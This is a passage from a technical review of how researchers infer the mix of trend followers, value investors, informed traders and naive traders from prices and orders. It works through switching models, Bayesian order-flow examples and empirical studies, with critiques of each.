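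News that spreads slowly has the same effect. In Hong and Stein (1999), *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, each "newswatcher" sees one piece of the news and does not work out the others' pieces from the price. The price therefore moves too little at first and then drifts. Trend followers can profit from the drift, but their trading eventually pushes the price too far.

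Whether the trend later reverses could therefore help identify its cause. Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014) found in *Frog in the Pan* that when information about a share arrives in many small steps, its returns keep going in the same direction and do not reverse in the long run. Momentum was strongest for these shares, at 5.94%. A trend that never reverses fits slow news better than it fits a crowd of trend followers. But any reversal comes too late to help anyone deciding whether to join the trend.

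Reversals can also have mechanical causes, so a trader who sees them cannot assume that anybody thinks the price is wrong. Recorded prices bounce between the bid and the ask even if the asset's value doesn't change. Futures prices move in fixed steps, and when the true price lies between two steps, the quoted price tends to alternate between them. In a later part of Aldridge's model, market makers who earn a spread for absorbing the crowd's orders also make feedback more negative.

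The conclusion also depends on the time lag. Farmer and Joshi simulated trend followers whose holdings depended on the price rise over the last ten periods. Returns one period apart had a correlation of about 0.2, while returns eleven periods apart had a correlation of about -0.2. These traders buy when the price rises and sell when that rise drops out of their ten-period window. Someone who looked only at the longer lag would wrongly conclude that contrarians dominated the market.

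An autocorrelation of zero is even harder to interpret. It can arise because traders are naive and their orders are unrelated to the last price move, because equal numbers of trend followers and contrarians place orders that cancel, or because the market switches between the two over a long sample. *Self-referential behaviour, overreaction and conventions in financial markets* describes a model of the last case, in which long-run autocorrelation is zero but the market spends long spells in which price changes tend to repeat and others in which they tend to reverse. Practitioners often describe markets this way. A trader can look for such spells in a shorter stretch of data, but three months has too few days to detect feedback of a tenth of the news scale.

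Feedback trading may also be common yet leave no trace in prices. In Noh (2026), *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders*, a market maker sees the combined orders of an informed trader, trend followers, contrarians and naive traders. The market maker knows how the trend followers and contrarians behave, estimates their positions, and sets the price equal to the asset's expected value. Nobody can then forecast price changes from public information, however much money follows trends. Real market makers know less, but the better they are at recognising predictable orders, the less a trader can learn from prices.

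### What real prices show

*Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* used 1,216 weeks of US share prices from 1962 to 1985. An index that weighted every share equally had a weekly autocorrelation of 30%, but the autocorrelation of individual shares was generally negative. A trader would have inferred trend following from the index and contrarian trading from the individual shares. Part of the index's apparent trend comes from small shares that trade infrequently, because their prices catch up with old news a week late. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that infrequent trading could not account for all of it.

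Portnaya examined SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, over 8,403 trading days from 1993 to 2026. Its daily returns had an autocorrelation of −0.081, more than seven standard errors from zero. In Aldridge's model, that corresponds to contrarian feedback of a tenth of the news scale, which would give a day's return the same sign as the previous day's 46% of the time. The signs matched 49.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50% in Portnaya's test. (Her test statistic implies 49.1%, still well above 46%.) The autocorrelation therefore suggests contrarian trading, while the sign count suggests almost none.

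Portnaya attributes the index's short-term reversal to bid-ask bounce and out-of-date prices for its members, and concludes that only the size of the next move is predictable. Her own numbers fit this explanation poorly. Bounce alone would require a gap of about 0.28% between the traded price and the midpoint, but the real gap is 0.01 to 0.03%. Bounce would also make the signs of successive returns flip, and out-of-date prices should make an index trend, as they did in Lo and MacKinlay's data. It is more likely that a few violent days account for most of the correlation, since it gives more weight to large moves. Portnaya found the strongest short-term reversal in the period since 2020, which includes the crash of March 2020.

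For *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues collected hourly prices for three crypto tokens (AAVE, ETC and SUI) from March 2024 to February 2026. With about 17,240 returns each, the two-hour variance ratios were 1.017, 1.017 and 1.010. The test statistics were 1.28, 0.78 and 0.78, all below the usual threshold of about 2 for rejecting a ratio of 1. Feedback of a tenth of the news scale would have given a ratio of 1.08, which these data rule out as an average over the two years. Daily prices for Bitcoin and Ether were also the closest to a random walk among the 21 assets Portnaya compared. Neither result shows whether feedback traders were absent, evenly matched or taking turns dominating.

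Large losses in the hourly data still came in runs. Spells of consecutive hours with losses above 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if hours were independent. These runs are better explained by volatile hours tending to follow one another than by trend followers, who also cause longer runs of falls. When volatile hours cluster, large losses fall next to each other even if the direction of the next move is unpredictable. The model omits this effect because it assumes that the scale of news never changes. Aldridge and colleagues therefore recommend controlling for volatility before drawing conclusions from such runs.

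Finding feedback that is weak but real takes much more data. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, pooled 30 years of daily prices from 24 futures markets and measured trends over ten different horizons. They modelled the next day's return, in units of a typical daily move, as

$$R = a + b\,\phi + c\,\phi^3 + \text{noise}$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the current trend relative to chance. They estimated $b$ at 0.0129 and $c$ at −0.0062. Weak trends therefore tend to continue and strong ones to reverse, with the change at a strength of about 1.4, before most statistical tests would recognise a trend at all. Safari and Schmidhuber attribute the continuation to herding and the reversal to prices returning to value. If they are right, the dominant group depends on how far the price has already moved, which a model with a constant $\beta$ cannot represent.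 It also depends on the horizon, since trends continued over periods from a few hours to a few years and reversed over shorter and longer ones.

The effect is tiny. The continuation of weak trends adds at most 0.7% of a typical daily move to the next day's expected return, and the reversal of a trend with a strength of 2 shifts that return by about 2.4% of a typical daily move. Getting the sign of a coefficient as small as $b$ right 95% of the time would require about 16,000 trading days of data from a single market, or more than sixty years. The coefficient has also been shrinking, and a straight-line fit to its decline reaches zero sometime between 2010 and 2030. Safari and Schmidhuber attribute the decline to so much money moving into trend following that it no longer works as well.

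## How is the share of each kind of trader estimated?

To estimate the share of each kind of trader, researchers need a model that turns any mix of traders into a forecast of the next price, because counting repeated signs or computing a variance ratio shows at most which type dominates. They search for the mix whose forecasts come closest to the prices that followed. Much of this work builds on a model that economists William Brock and Cars Hommes published in 1997 and 1998, in which traders move to whichever strategy has recently earned more.

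### The switching model

Traders divide their money between a share and a safe asset that pays interest. They agree on the share's fundamental value but disagree about how long a wrong price will last. Let $x_t$ be the gap between price and value in period $t$. Each period has four steps.

1. Each type $h$ forecasts the next gap as a multiple of the last one it saw, $\varphi_h x_{t-1}$. Traders place their orders before they know today's price, so they cannot use today's gap.
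2. Each type buys in proportion to the return it expects above the interest rate.
3. The price settles where purchases equal sales. The gap is then an average of the forecasts, weighted by each type's share $n_{h,t}$:

$$R\,x_t = \sum_h n_{h,t}\,\varphi_h\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

4. Traders compare the latest profits $\pi$ and choose their strategies for the next period. The shares follow a logit formula:

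$$n_{h,t} = \frac{e^{\gamma \pi_{h,t-1}}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma \pi_{k,t-1}}}$$

$R$ is slightly above 1 and reflects the return that investors require, less the growth of the company's payouts. Traders with $\varphi$ below 1 act as value investors because they expect the gap to shrink, while those with $\varphi$ above 1 act as trend followers because they expect it to widen. These trend followers extrapolate the gap rather than the price, so they bet that a share priced below its value will fall further below it.

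The coefficient $\gamma$ is called the intensity of choice. Suppose one of two strategies earned 0.1 more than the other last period. If $\gamma$ is 0, traders ignore profits and split evenly. If $\gamma$ is 10, 73% of them choose the better strategy, and if it is 50, more than 99% do.

A strategy's profit is the product of the bet it made and what then happened:

$$\pi_{h,t-1} \propto (\varphi_h x_{t-3} - R\,x_{t-2})(x_{t-1} - R\,x_{t-2})$$

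When an overpriced stock becomes more overpriced, trend followers profit, more traders join them, and the gap widens again. Because the formula contains only past gaps, anyone who knows the value, the two $\varphi$s and $\gamma$ can calculate the share of each kind of trader in every period from the price record. These are shares of investors, not of capital, because the model gives every investor the same appetite for risk.

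### Estimating the shares by regression

Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan (2007), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Stock Prices*, fitted a two-type version to yearly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2003. They valued the index at a fixed multiple of dividends, using the Gordon growth model, which assumes that a share's payouts grow at a constant rate forever. The multiple was 18.6 until 1950 and 29.6 afterwards, because investors seemed to demand a smaller reward for risk after the war. They then used nonlinear regression to find the $\varphi$s and the $\gamma$ that minimised the errors in predicting each year's gap. As a check, they repeated the estimation with the index valued at 13.4 times its average earnings over ten years.

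| | Value from dividends | Value from earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Value investors' $\varphi$ | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Trend followers' $\varphi$ | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| $\gamma$ (standard error) | 10.3 (6.9) | 7.5 (4.9) |
| Share of variance explained | 82% | 77% |

Value investors expect half of any gap to close in about two and a half years. With the dividend multiple and the post-war $R$ of 1.034, the gap tends to widen only if value investors make up less than 27% of the market.

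The estimated shares vary between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Before the 1990s, trend followers never dominated for more than two years in a row. In the late 1990s almost everyone followed the trend for several years, and in 2000 almost everyone switched back. Surveys from the period give this some support. In early 2000, about half of individual investors thought the stock market was overvalued and under 10% thought it undervalued, yet prices had been rising for years. But opinions about value don't show how many respondents were trading on the trend.

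The high share of explained variance is weak evidence for the two-type model, because a gap that lasts for years is easy to predict from the year before. A fairer comparison is with a model that has a single type of trader, who always expects the price to return to value at the same rate. By the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, the gain from having two types is about the same as cutting the typical error by 3 or 4%. In the published version of the paper, a bootstrap test, which estimates how large a gain chance alone would produce, still rejected the single-type model.

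Modeling two types of trader also changes long-range forecasts. Starting from the end of 2003, both models predicted that the price-dividend ratio would most likely fall. The two-type model also gave it an over 30% chance of climbing above 75, because trend followers might take over again.

The estimate of $\gamma$ is less than two standard errors from zero in both columns. Lux and Zwinkels (2018), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, explain why the usual significance test is misleading here. Once $\gamma$ is large enough to push the shares close to 0 or 1, raising it further changes almost nothing, so it cannot be estimated precisely from the data.

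Suppose the price-dividend ratio is 5, 6 and 7 points above its fundamental value in three successive years. With $\gamma$ at 10.3, the estimated share of value investors is about one in four million. With $\gamma$ one standard error lower, at 3.4, it is 0.7%. The two values of $\gamma$ give forecasts of next year's gap that differ by 0.02 points, while the model's typical error is 4.8 points. The regression can therefore show that trend followers dominated, but a figure such as "99% trend followers" has little meaning.

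Lux and Zwinkels recommend judging switching by whether it improves the fit. They also warn against comparing $\gamma$ across markets, because its size depends on the model's units of profit. A formula that uses relative profits avoids this problem.

### Simulating many candidate mixes

In the regression, the shares follow exactly from past prices. In more realistic models, individual traders choose partly at random or copy one another, so the shares can't be calculated from prices alone. A particle filter estimates them by simulating many candidate mixes and giving more weight to those that better predicted the next price. *Estimation of agent-based models using sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lux, 2018) uses this method to fit two such models to financial data and compares how well they fit.

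For example, suppose trend followers hold either 20%, 50% or 80% of the capital that reacts to price moves, and contrarians hold the rest. Suppose their trades move the price by 0.2 × (trend followers' share − contrarians' share) × the last price move. Yesterday the price rose 2%, and random news moves it by about 1% a day.

1. The filter starts by giving each candidate a weight of one third.
2. Each candidate predicts today's move. The predictions are −0.24% if trend followers hold 20%, zero if they hold 50%, and +0.24% if they hold 80%.
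3. The price in fact rises 1%. This is likeliest under the 80% candidate, so the weights become 0.25, 0.33 and 0.41.
4. The filter copies heavily weighted candidates and drops lightly weighted ones. It then lets each survivor's mix change a little, as the model says traders would, and repeats the process the next day.

The average of the candidates is now a trend-following share of 55%, up from 50%. One day's price gives little information, as in the earlier calculations with repeated signs, but a real filter uses thousands of candidates and many days. The filter also scores the model's fixed coefficients, because good coefficients make the actual prices more likely on average. This takes more computing time, since the filter has to run again for every set of coefficients.

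Many researchers use a method that takes less computation. They adjust a simulated market until its returns match real returns in summary statistics, such as the number of large moves and the amount of volatility clustering. This gives fixed coefficients but doesn't show how the shares change over time. It also relies on a kind of statistic that can be the same in a market of trend followers as in a market of contrarians.

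Klein and Urbig (2023), in *Who Drives the Market?*, estimated how the shares change over time in another way. No data set pairs real prices with the true shares of each type of trader, so they generated training data from a simulated market in which the shares were known. They trained a neural network to infer the shares from the simulated prices, then applied it to daily S&P 500 prices. The estimated share of trend followers was large during crises, crashes and bubbles, and it agreed with the regression's estimate for the late 1990s.

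However, Klein and Urbig found that the network relied mainly on volatility. In the simulated market, high volatility is a good sign that there are many trend followers. In a real market, a war or a banking crisis could raise volatility with no change in the mix, and the network would probably still estimate a larger share of trend followers.

### Fitting value and trend to two centuries of prices

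Majewski and colleagues dropped the assumption that value is a multiple of dividends and estimated it from prices. Their model extends one that the economist Carl Chiarella published in 1992. With $p$ for the logarithm of the price and one step per month, it is

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = \kappa\,(v_t - p_t) + \beta \tanh\!\left(\frac{m_t}{2 s_m}\right) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + g + \eta_{t+1}$$

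The coefficient $\kappa$ is the weight of value investors, and $\beta$ is the weight of trend followers. The trend signal $m_t$ is an average of past returns that mostly reflects the last six months or so, and $s_m$ is its standard deviation. The random terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ stand for naive trading and for news about value, and $g$ is the long-run growth of value.

Nobody observes the value $v$, so Majewski and colleagues estimated it together with the coefficients, alternating between two steps until the answer stopped changing. In the first step, a Kalman filter uses a guess at the coefficients to predict each month's price, then splits the prediction error between a change in value and noise, according to how variable each is. The second step takes the resulting path for value and finds the coefficients that make the prices most likely. The method needs no data on dividends or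 earnings, so it works for wheat and the yen.

They used monthly prices for seven stock indices, seven commodities, six currencies and seven government bonds. Some of the data go back to 1800, and they left out wars and periods when governments fixed prices. Every asset in a class shares the same $\kappa$ and $\beta$. The last two columns of the table give the typical monthly sizes of $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$.

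| | $\kappa$ (value) | $\beta$ (trend) | Naive trading | News about value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock indices | 0.015 | 0.015 | 3.6–5.9% | 1.8% |
| Commodities | 0.094 | 0.020 | 6.2–18.2% | 3.6% |
| Currencies | 0.017 | 0.005 | 1.9–3.4% | 1.0% |
| Government bonds | 0.086 | 0.013 | 3.6–8.7% | 4.1% |

If US shares stand 65% above value, a logarithmic gap of 0.5, during an upward trend of one standard deviation, value investors push the price down by 0.75% a month and trend followers push it up by 0.7%, so they nearly cancel. Naive trading typically moves the price by 4.3% in either direction. Majewski and colleagues conclude that, for every asset, naive trading matters more than news about value. Their estimates support this for stocks, commodities and currencies, but not for all bonds. For Canadian bonds, the estimate for naive trading is smaller than the one for news about value, and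 the bond estimates of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The fit is in line with these sizes. The trend signal alone explains 1.3% of the variation in monthly returns when the regression allows strong trends to reverse. The gap between price and value explains about 4%, and the two together explain nearly 7%. A trader working in real time would probably predict returns less well. Majewski and colleagues plot value paths from a smoother, which estimates each month's value using later prices as well as earlier ones. If the regressions used the same paths, part of the 7% depends on prices the trader would not yet have seen.

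Trends and gaps also need to be in the same regression. The reversal of strong trends, which Safari and Schmidhuber also found, disappears once the regression controls for the gap. This suggests that value investors cause the reversal. Estimating the weight of trend followers from trends alone would therefore give too small a number, because value investors offset part of the trend followers' effect.

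Majewski and colleagues then added a term in the cube of the gap, so that value investors respond more than proportionally to large gaps. For stock indices, these investors barely trade when the price is within about 20% of value. At a gap of 0.5 they push the price back by 2.8% a month, nearly four times as much as in the proportional version. Because they barely trade when the gap is small, the price wanders until the gap is large. This can explain why the US and Canadian markets seem to spend more time clearly above or below value than near it. A formal test found two peaks in the distribution of gaps for both countries.

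Recent work uses models from the same family. Kurth and colleagues measured the trend signal from changes in the gap between price and value instead of changes in the price, since a steadily growing market would otherwise appear to have a permanent trend. They too found that only a nonlinear version reproduces the two peaks. *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model* (2025) derives how often the price should be at each distance from value. Without noise, the price in this model either settles at value or oscillates around it forever, depending on the weight of trend followers. With the linear estimates for the US, the price would keep oscillating only if $\beta$ were about 0.030, twice its estimated size.

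These estimates don't give the current mix of traders, because $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are constant over the whole sample, which spans two centuries for some assets. Majewski and colleagues leave weights that change over time to later research.

### Rebuilding a hidden population

Other researchers try to build an artificial crowd that behaves like the real one, without labeling traders "value" or "trend". Each agent sees the last few price moves as a string of rises and falls. It holds several strategies, each a lookup table that gives "buy" or "sell" for every possible string, and uses whichever table has scored best so far. Tables score by picking the less popular side in a minority game and the more popular side in a majority game. A common variant of the majority game rewards buying just before a rise, as a real market does.

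To model a real index, researchers generate crowds with random tables, feed them the actual price history, and keep the crowds whose combined orders best match the index. They then let these crowds trade one more day and use the result as a forecast.

Andersen and Sornette, in *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems*, noticed that a crowd of agents is sometimes committed to a trade in advance. Suppose an agent's strategy table gives "sell" both after three falls and after two falls and a rise. If the last three moves were falls, the agent will sell the day after tomorrow whatever happens tomorrow. When agents committed to the same trade outnumber everyone else, the direction of the price two days ahead is certain within the game. In a simulated minority game with 101 agents, this happened on 17.5% of days, although it would almost never happen if agents held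 unrelated strategies.

Andersen and Sornette fitted ten crowds to 61 days of the Nasdaq Composite index and forecast the next 62. The crowds got the direction right on 53% of all days, which is no better than chance. The success rate rose to 67% on the 39 days when the committed group passed a low size threshold and 82% on the 17 days when it passed a higher one, then fell to 70% on the ten days when it passed a still higher one. Random guessing would get 14 or more of 17 days right less than 1% of the time. But those 17 days were the best moderately sized set among ten overlapping sets, so the evidence for predictable days is suggestive at most.

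*Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms* (Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover, 2010) reports a much larger test. For each forecast, a genetic algorithm repeatedly kept and recombined the crowds that best matched the Nasdaq's recent returns. The researchers then used the ten best crowds to forecast the next day. They did this for 606 forecasts and five kinds of crowd. The delayed kinds score an agent's choice by the next day's return.

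| Kind of crowd | All 606 forecasts | 202 in trending periods | 404 in other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Delayed minority | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Majority | 57% | 66% | 53% |
| Delayed majority | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Half minority, half majority | 56% | 67% | 51% |

All five beat random guessing over the full set, and each result was significant at the 2% level. Nearly all of the success came from trending periods, and outside them no result was significant at the usual 5% level.

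Wiesinger and colleagues defined a trending period as one with at least twice as many moves in one direction as in the other. Always guessing that direction would have been right at least 67% of the time, which matches the best crowd's accuracy. Comparing the crowds with random guesses does not show whether they learned anything beyond the direction of the trend. Counting recent rises and falls would reveal that direction with far less computing. April and May 1984 fall in both a trending and a non-trending period, so the 606 forecasts cover fewer than 606 days.

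A bigger problem for estimating the mix is that crowds with opposite motives forecast about equally well. The standard error of a success rate over 606 forecasts is about two percentage points, so 55% for the minority game and 57% for the majority game are practically the same. Wiesinger and colleagues suggest that real trends contain small corrections, which minority players pick up. Lookup tables may also be flexible enough to imitate the same 25 or so days of prices under either motive.

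### Why different mixes fit the same prices

A price series gives one number per period, but the researcher wants to estimate at least three things from it: the asset's value, the weight of value investors and the weight of trend followers. Several different combinations of these produce the same prices, which is called an identification problem, and more data doesn't necessarily solve it.

The assumed fundamental value is the largest source of error, because it determines whether a price rise counts as evidence of value investors or trend followers. Suppose the price-dividend ratio rises from 24 to 25. If value is 29.6 times dividends, as Boswijk and colleagues assume for the years after 1950, the stock was cheap and value investors seem to be pushing its price towards value. If value is still 18.6 times dividends, the stock was already expensive and trend followers seem to be pushing its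 price further above value.

Researchers usually hold the required rate of return constant when they model value, which makes value very smooth. Lux and Zwinkels point out that this can attribute too much of the movement in prices to traders' behaviour. They report that Hommes and in 't Veld (2017) tested this in *Booms busts and behavioural heterogeneity* by fitting the two-type model to US data with two definitions of value, one of which lets the required return vary, and found two types under both.

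Other substitutes change what "value investor" means. If value is a moving average of past prices, value investors become a kind of technical trader. If it is the price of the same share on another exchange, they become arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets.

Majewski and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating value from prices. Their method assumes that prices tend to return to value, so it cannot provide independent evidence that they do. It also gives different results from dividend-based estimates, which, with a constant discount rate, make US shares look overpriced ever since the 1970s. Under their method, prices move above and below value over that period.

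Even with the same data and method, the estimate depends on the form of the demand rule. At a gap of 0.5, the cubic version makes value investors nearly four times as powerful as the linear one does. Yet the two versions fit the prices about equally well. The cubic version explains 7.0% of the variation in returns, compared with 6.8% for the linear one. Majewski and colleagues' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the data, are higher for the cubic version on the US, British and Canadian stock indices, lower on the other four, and slightly lower over all seven.

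Even if a researcher knows value and the right demand rules, the estimated $\kappa$ is still the product of an order's price impact and the size of value investors' orders. Doubling the capital and halving the price impact gives exactly the same prices. The ratio of $\kappa$ to $\beta$ removes price impact, but converting it into shares of capital requires knowing how much each type trades per dollar it manages, which cannot be estimated from prices.

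Researchers often test their methods on simulated prices, where they know the right answer. Kukacka and Barunik (2017), in *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood*, reliably recovered the coefficients of the Brock and Hommes model this way. On real stock markets they found significant coefficients for both trading rules but, like Boswijk and colleagues, no significant $\gamma$. A test on simulated prices shows that a method works if the model is right, but real markets may contain types of trader that the model omits.

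One such type is a trader who does this kind of estimation. In *Smart Agents and Sentiment in the Heterogeneous Agent Model*, Vacha, Barunik and Vosvrda (2009) simulated a switching market with 40 strategies. Five of these used recent gaps between price and value to estimate how fast the gap was growing or shrinking. Adding these five made the gaps last longer and produced more extreme ones. An outsider fitting a two-type model to such a market could easily mistake traders using these strategies for trend followers.

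A good fit may also have no trading value. Lux and Zwinkels describe earlier work in which Lux used surveys to measure investors' opinions about the German stock market instead of inferring them from prices. Short-run sentiment had a significant effect on the index, but Lux could not use it to forecast prices profitably on new data.

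## Can orders and news reveal which kind of trader is active?

Order records can help when several mixes of traders could explain the same prices. Every order has a direction, a size, a price and a time, and later news shows whether the buyers were right. By combining orders and news, a trader can sometimes tell naive traders from informed ones, who know something about an asset's value that is not yet in its price. Telling value investors from trend followers is harder, and the experiments that come closest to doing so rely on information that exchanges don't publish.

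### What one order reveals about value

The standard model of learning from single orders comes from a 1985 paper by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit of a stock. A market maker takes the other side without knowing whether the trader is informed.

Suppose the stock is worth either \$110 or \$90, with equal probability. A fraction $\alpha$ of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth \$110 and sell if it is worth \$90. The rest are naive and buy or sell with equal probability. The chance that the next order is a buy is then

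$$\Pr(\text{buy}\mid 110)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2},\qquad \Pr(\text{buy}\mid 90)=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

By Bayes' rule, a buy order multiplies the odds in favour of \$110 by the ratio of these two numbers, $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. If a fifth of traders are informed, one buy order raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, the probability of \$110 from 0.5 to 0.6, and the expected value from \$100 to \$102. A sell order divides the odds by the same ratio, so a buy followed by a sell leaves the estimate unchanged.

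| Assumed fraction informed | Odds multiplier per buy | Expected value after one buy | After three buys in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | \$100.50 | \$101.49 |
| 20% | 1.50 | \$102.00 | \$105.43 |
| 50% | 3.00 | \$105.00 | \$109.29 |

The market maker has to quote prices before knowing whether the next customer will buy or sell. With a fifth of traders informed, a market maker who just breaks even sells at \$102 and buys at \$98, the expected values after a customer buys and after a customer sells. The gap is $\alpha$ times the \$20 range of possible values. An outsider could read the market maker's estimate of $\alpha$ from the quotes, but only roughly, because real spreads also cover the market maker's costs and risk, and outsiders don't know the range of values the market maker has in mind.

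Two traders can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same three purchases and still disagree by almost \$4 about an asset's value, if one assumes that 5% of traders are informed and the other assumes 20%. Each estimate depends on the assumed mix as well as the orders, and the actual mix isn't public.

Orders contain some evidence about the mix because informed traders all trade on the same side. If half the traders in one market are informed and none are in another, ten orders that split into eight buys and two sells are 3.2 times as likely in the first market, while an even split is 4.2 times as likely in the second. Someone who initially considered the two markets equally likely would put the probability of informed trading at 0.76 after the eight-to-two split and 0.19 after the even one. *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* (Peress and Schmidt, 2021) describes a 1992 model by Easley and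 O'Hara in which market makers learn this way, using both the direction and the frequency of orders to judge whether anybody has private information.

The calculation assumes that naive traders act independently. If they all buy because of the same rumour, their orders are as lopsided as those of informed traders, and counting orders cannot distinguish the two groups.

### When the others may be trading on noise

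Banerjee and Green (2015), in *Signal or noise?*, study a market where one group trades on a signal about the next dividend. The signal is either real information or pure noise, and the group believes in it either way. Other traders are rational but have no signal of their own. They can infer the signal from prices and quantities, but they cannot tell from orders alone whether it is real information.

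Let $S$ be the signal, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the dividend around its normal level, and $\lambda$ the reliability of a real signal on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the uninformed traders give to the signal being real. Their expectation and variance for the dividend surprise are

$$E = q\lambda S,\qquad V=\sigma^2(1-q\lambda)+q(1-q)(\lambda S)^2$$

The last term reflects uncertainty about whether the other traders are informed. It is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $q$ is one half. It also grows with the square of the signal, because a more extreme signal widens the gap between the expected dividend if the others are informed and the expected dividend if they aren't.

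This doubt makes prices fall more on bad news than they rise on good news. The price is an average of the two groups' expectations, weighted towards the group that is more certain, minus a discount for risk. A bad signal lowers the price both by lowering expectations and by raising doubt. A good signal raises expectations, but the extra doubt offsets part of the gain. For example, with $\sigma=\$1$, $\lambda=0.75$ and $q=0.5$, a signal of +2 or −2 leads the other group to expect a dividend \$1.50 above or below normal, and the uninformed traders' variance nearly doubles, from 0.63 to 1.19. If the discount for risk is fairly large (risk aversion times the number of shares equal to 4, ignoring interest), the price rises by \$1.26 on the good signal and falls by \$1.48 on the bad one. Banerjee and Green prove that if the concern about risk is large enough, a better signal can even lower the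 price.

Real prices do react unevenly to good and bad news. Banerjee and Green cite a 1994 study by Skinner in which the average price reaction to bad news in companies' voluntary disclosures was twice the reaction to good news. But uneven reactions are weak evidence that traders doubt one another, because other kinds of uncertainty can also cause them. In a 1999 model by Veronesi, which Banerjee and Green compare with their own, investors overreact to bad news in good times because they are unsure about the state of the economy.

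The uninformed traders learn about the others when the dividend arrives. If the signal was real, it should lie close to the dividend surprise $d$. If it was noise, the two are unrelated. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{f(S\mid d)}{f(S)}$$

where $f(S\mid d)$ is the likelihood of the signal if it was real and $f(S)$ its likelihood if it was noise. In the example, suppose the signal was +2. If the dividend then comes in \$1.50 above normal, as the other traders expected, $q$ rises from 0.50 to 0.86. If it comes in only \$0.50 above, $q$ falls to 0.23, and if it comes in exactly normal, to 0.02.

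A single dividend can therefore reveal more about which kind of trader is active than months of price signs, which took about 240 days to give a confident answer in the earlier example. This assumes that the signal's reliability is 0.75. Moving from even odds to a probability of 0.95 then takes about four dividends on average. With a reliability of 0.1, it takes about 56, or fourteen years of quarterly dividends. A real trader would also have to infer the signal from messy orders, which the model assumes traders can do perfectly.

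In the version that Banerjee and Green simulate, the kind of trader on the other side can also change. It stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75, so a 0.86 probability that today's traders are of a given kind implies a 0.68 probability that tomorrow's are of that kind. Even certainty about today's traders would raise the forecast for tomorrow's to only 0.75.

Volatility in the model depends on what the uninformed traders believe about the others. With a reliability of 0.75, the stock's volatility is 22% when they are sure the others are informed and 30% when they think the chances are even. If they are confident that the others are informed, a large dividend surprise in either direction makes them doubt it, which raises future volatility. When they start out 95% sure, a surprise of two standard deviations adds about seven percentage points. If they are instead nearly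 sure that the others know nothing, an unsurprising dividend raises volatility by making them wonder whether the others are informed. Banerjee and Green chose the coefficients behind these figures and did not fit them to a market. The results still give another reason to distrust methods like Klein and Urbig's neural network, which took high volatility as a sign of trend followers. In this model, volatility rises when traders become less sure who is in the market, whether or not the mix has changed.

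Papadimitriou (2023), in *Trading under uncertainty about other market participants*, models a market with informed and naive traders in unknown proportions. Extreme news makes traders less sure about both the asset's value and the mix, and prices become less informative. The mix is therefore hardest to infer just after the biggest announcements, when a trader might most want to know it. In a version with several periods, slow learning about the mix produces momentum, which is another way a trend can arise without trend followers.

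### Informed traders have to guess as well

Informed traders also want to know the mix, since they make their money from naive ones. In Hong and Rady (2000), *Strategic Trading and Learning about Liquidity*, market makers know whether the volume of naive trading is high or low, but informed traders must infer it from past prices. When the volume is low, each order moves the price more, because more of the order flow is likely to be informed. So when informed traders see a price far from the value that public news implied, they infer that naive trading is probably low and trade less on what they know.

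Traders also have to judge whether others have already traded on the same news. In Peress and Schmidt's model, a stock's value is the sum of two independent parts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the price already reflects one of them. A speculator learns one part and initially thinks it is equally likely to be the part in the price or the other one. Suppose the speculator's news is good. If the price has fallen, the part in the price must be bad, so the news is new. If the price has risen, Bayes' rule gives a probability of two thirds that the news is old. The speculator should therefore buy less after a rise than after a fall.

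Market makers who understand this should treat a purchase as less informative after a price rise than after a fall, and move the price less in response. Peress and Schmidt tested this on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1993 to 2014. They found that price impact was lower on days with net buying if the stock had recently risen, and on days with net selling if it had recently fallen. Two better-known explanations of uneven price impact predict the opposite, because they treat a string of purchases either as an informed trader building a position or as a strain on the market maker's inventory. The pattern was weaker for large companies that many analysts follow, and just after earnings announcements, when everyone has a better idea of what the price reflects.

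The test measures average price impact, so it cannot show what any market maker believed. But it suggests that a forecaster should not treat every purchase as equally strong evidence of informed buying. A purchase after a price rise is more likely to come from a trend follower or someone trading on old news.

### Picking out retail orders in public data

Retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves, are the closest thing to an identifiable group of naive traders. Brokers usually send retail orders to wholesalers, firms that fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Wholesalers often give the customer a price a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote, and these fractional prices leave a trace of retail trading in US trade records.

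*Tracking Retail Investor Activity* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses these fractions of a cent to identify retail trades among those that firms report as taking place off the exchanges. A price just below a round cent, such as \$20.0299, marks a retail purchase, because the buyer paid a little less than the \$20.03 on offer. A price just above a round cent marks a retail sale. The method ignores prices close to a half cent, since institutions often trade at the midpoint between the best quotes.

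Shares that retail investors bought on balance outperformed shares they sold by about 0.1% over the following week. Less than half of this difference came from retail investors continuing to buy the same shares. This suggests that retail buyers are not simply naive, and that a trader who bet against them by default would have lost money even before trading costs.

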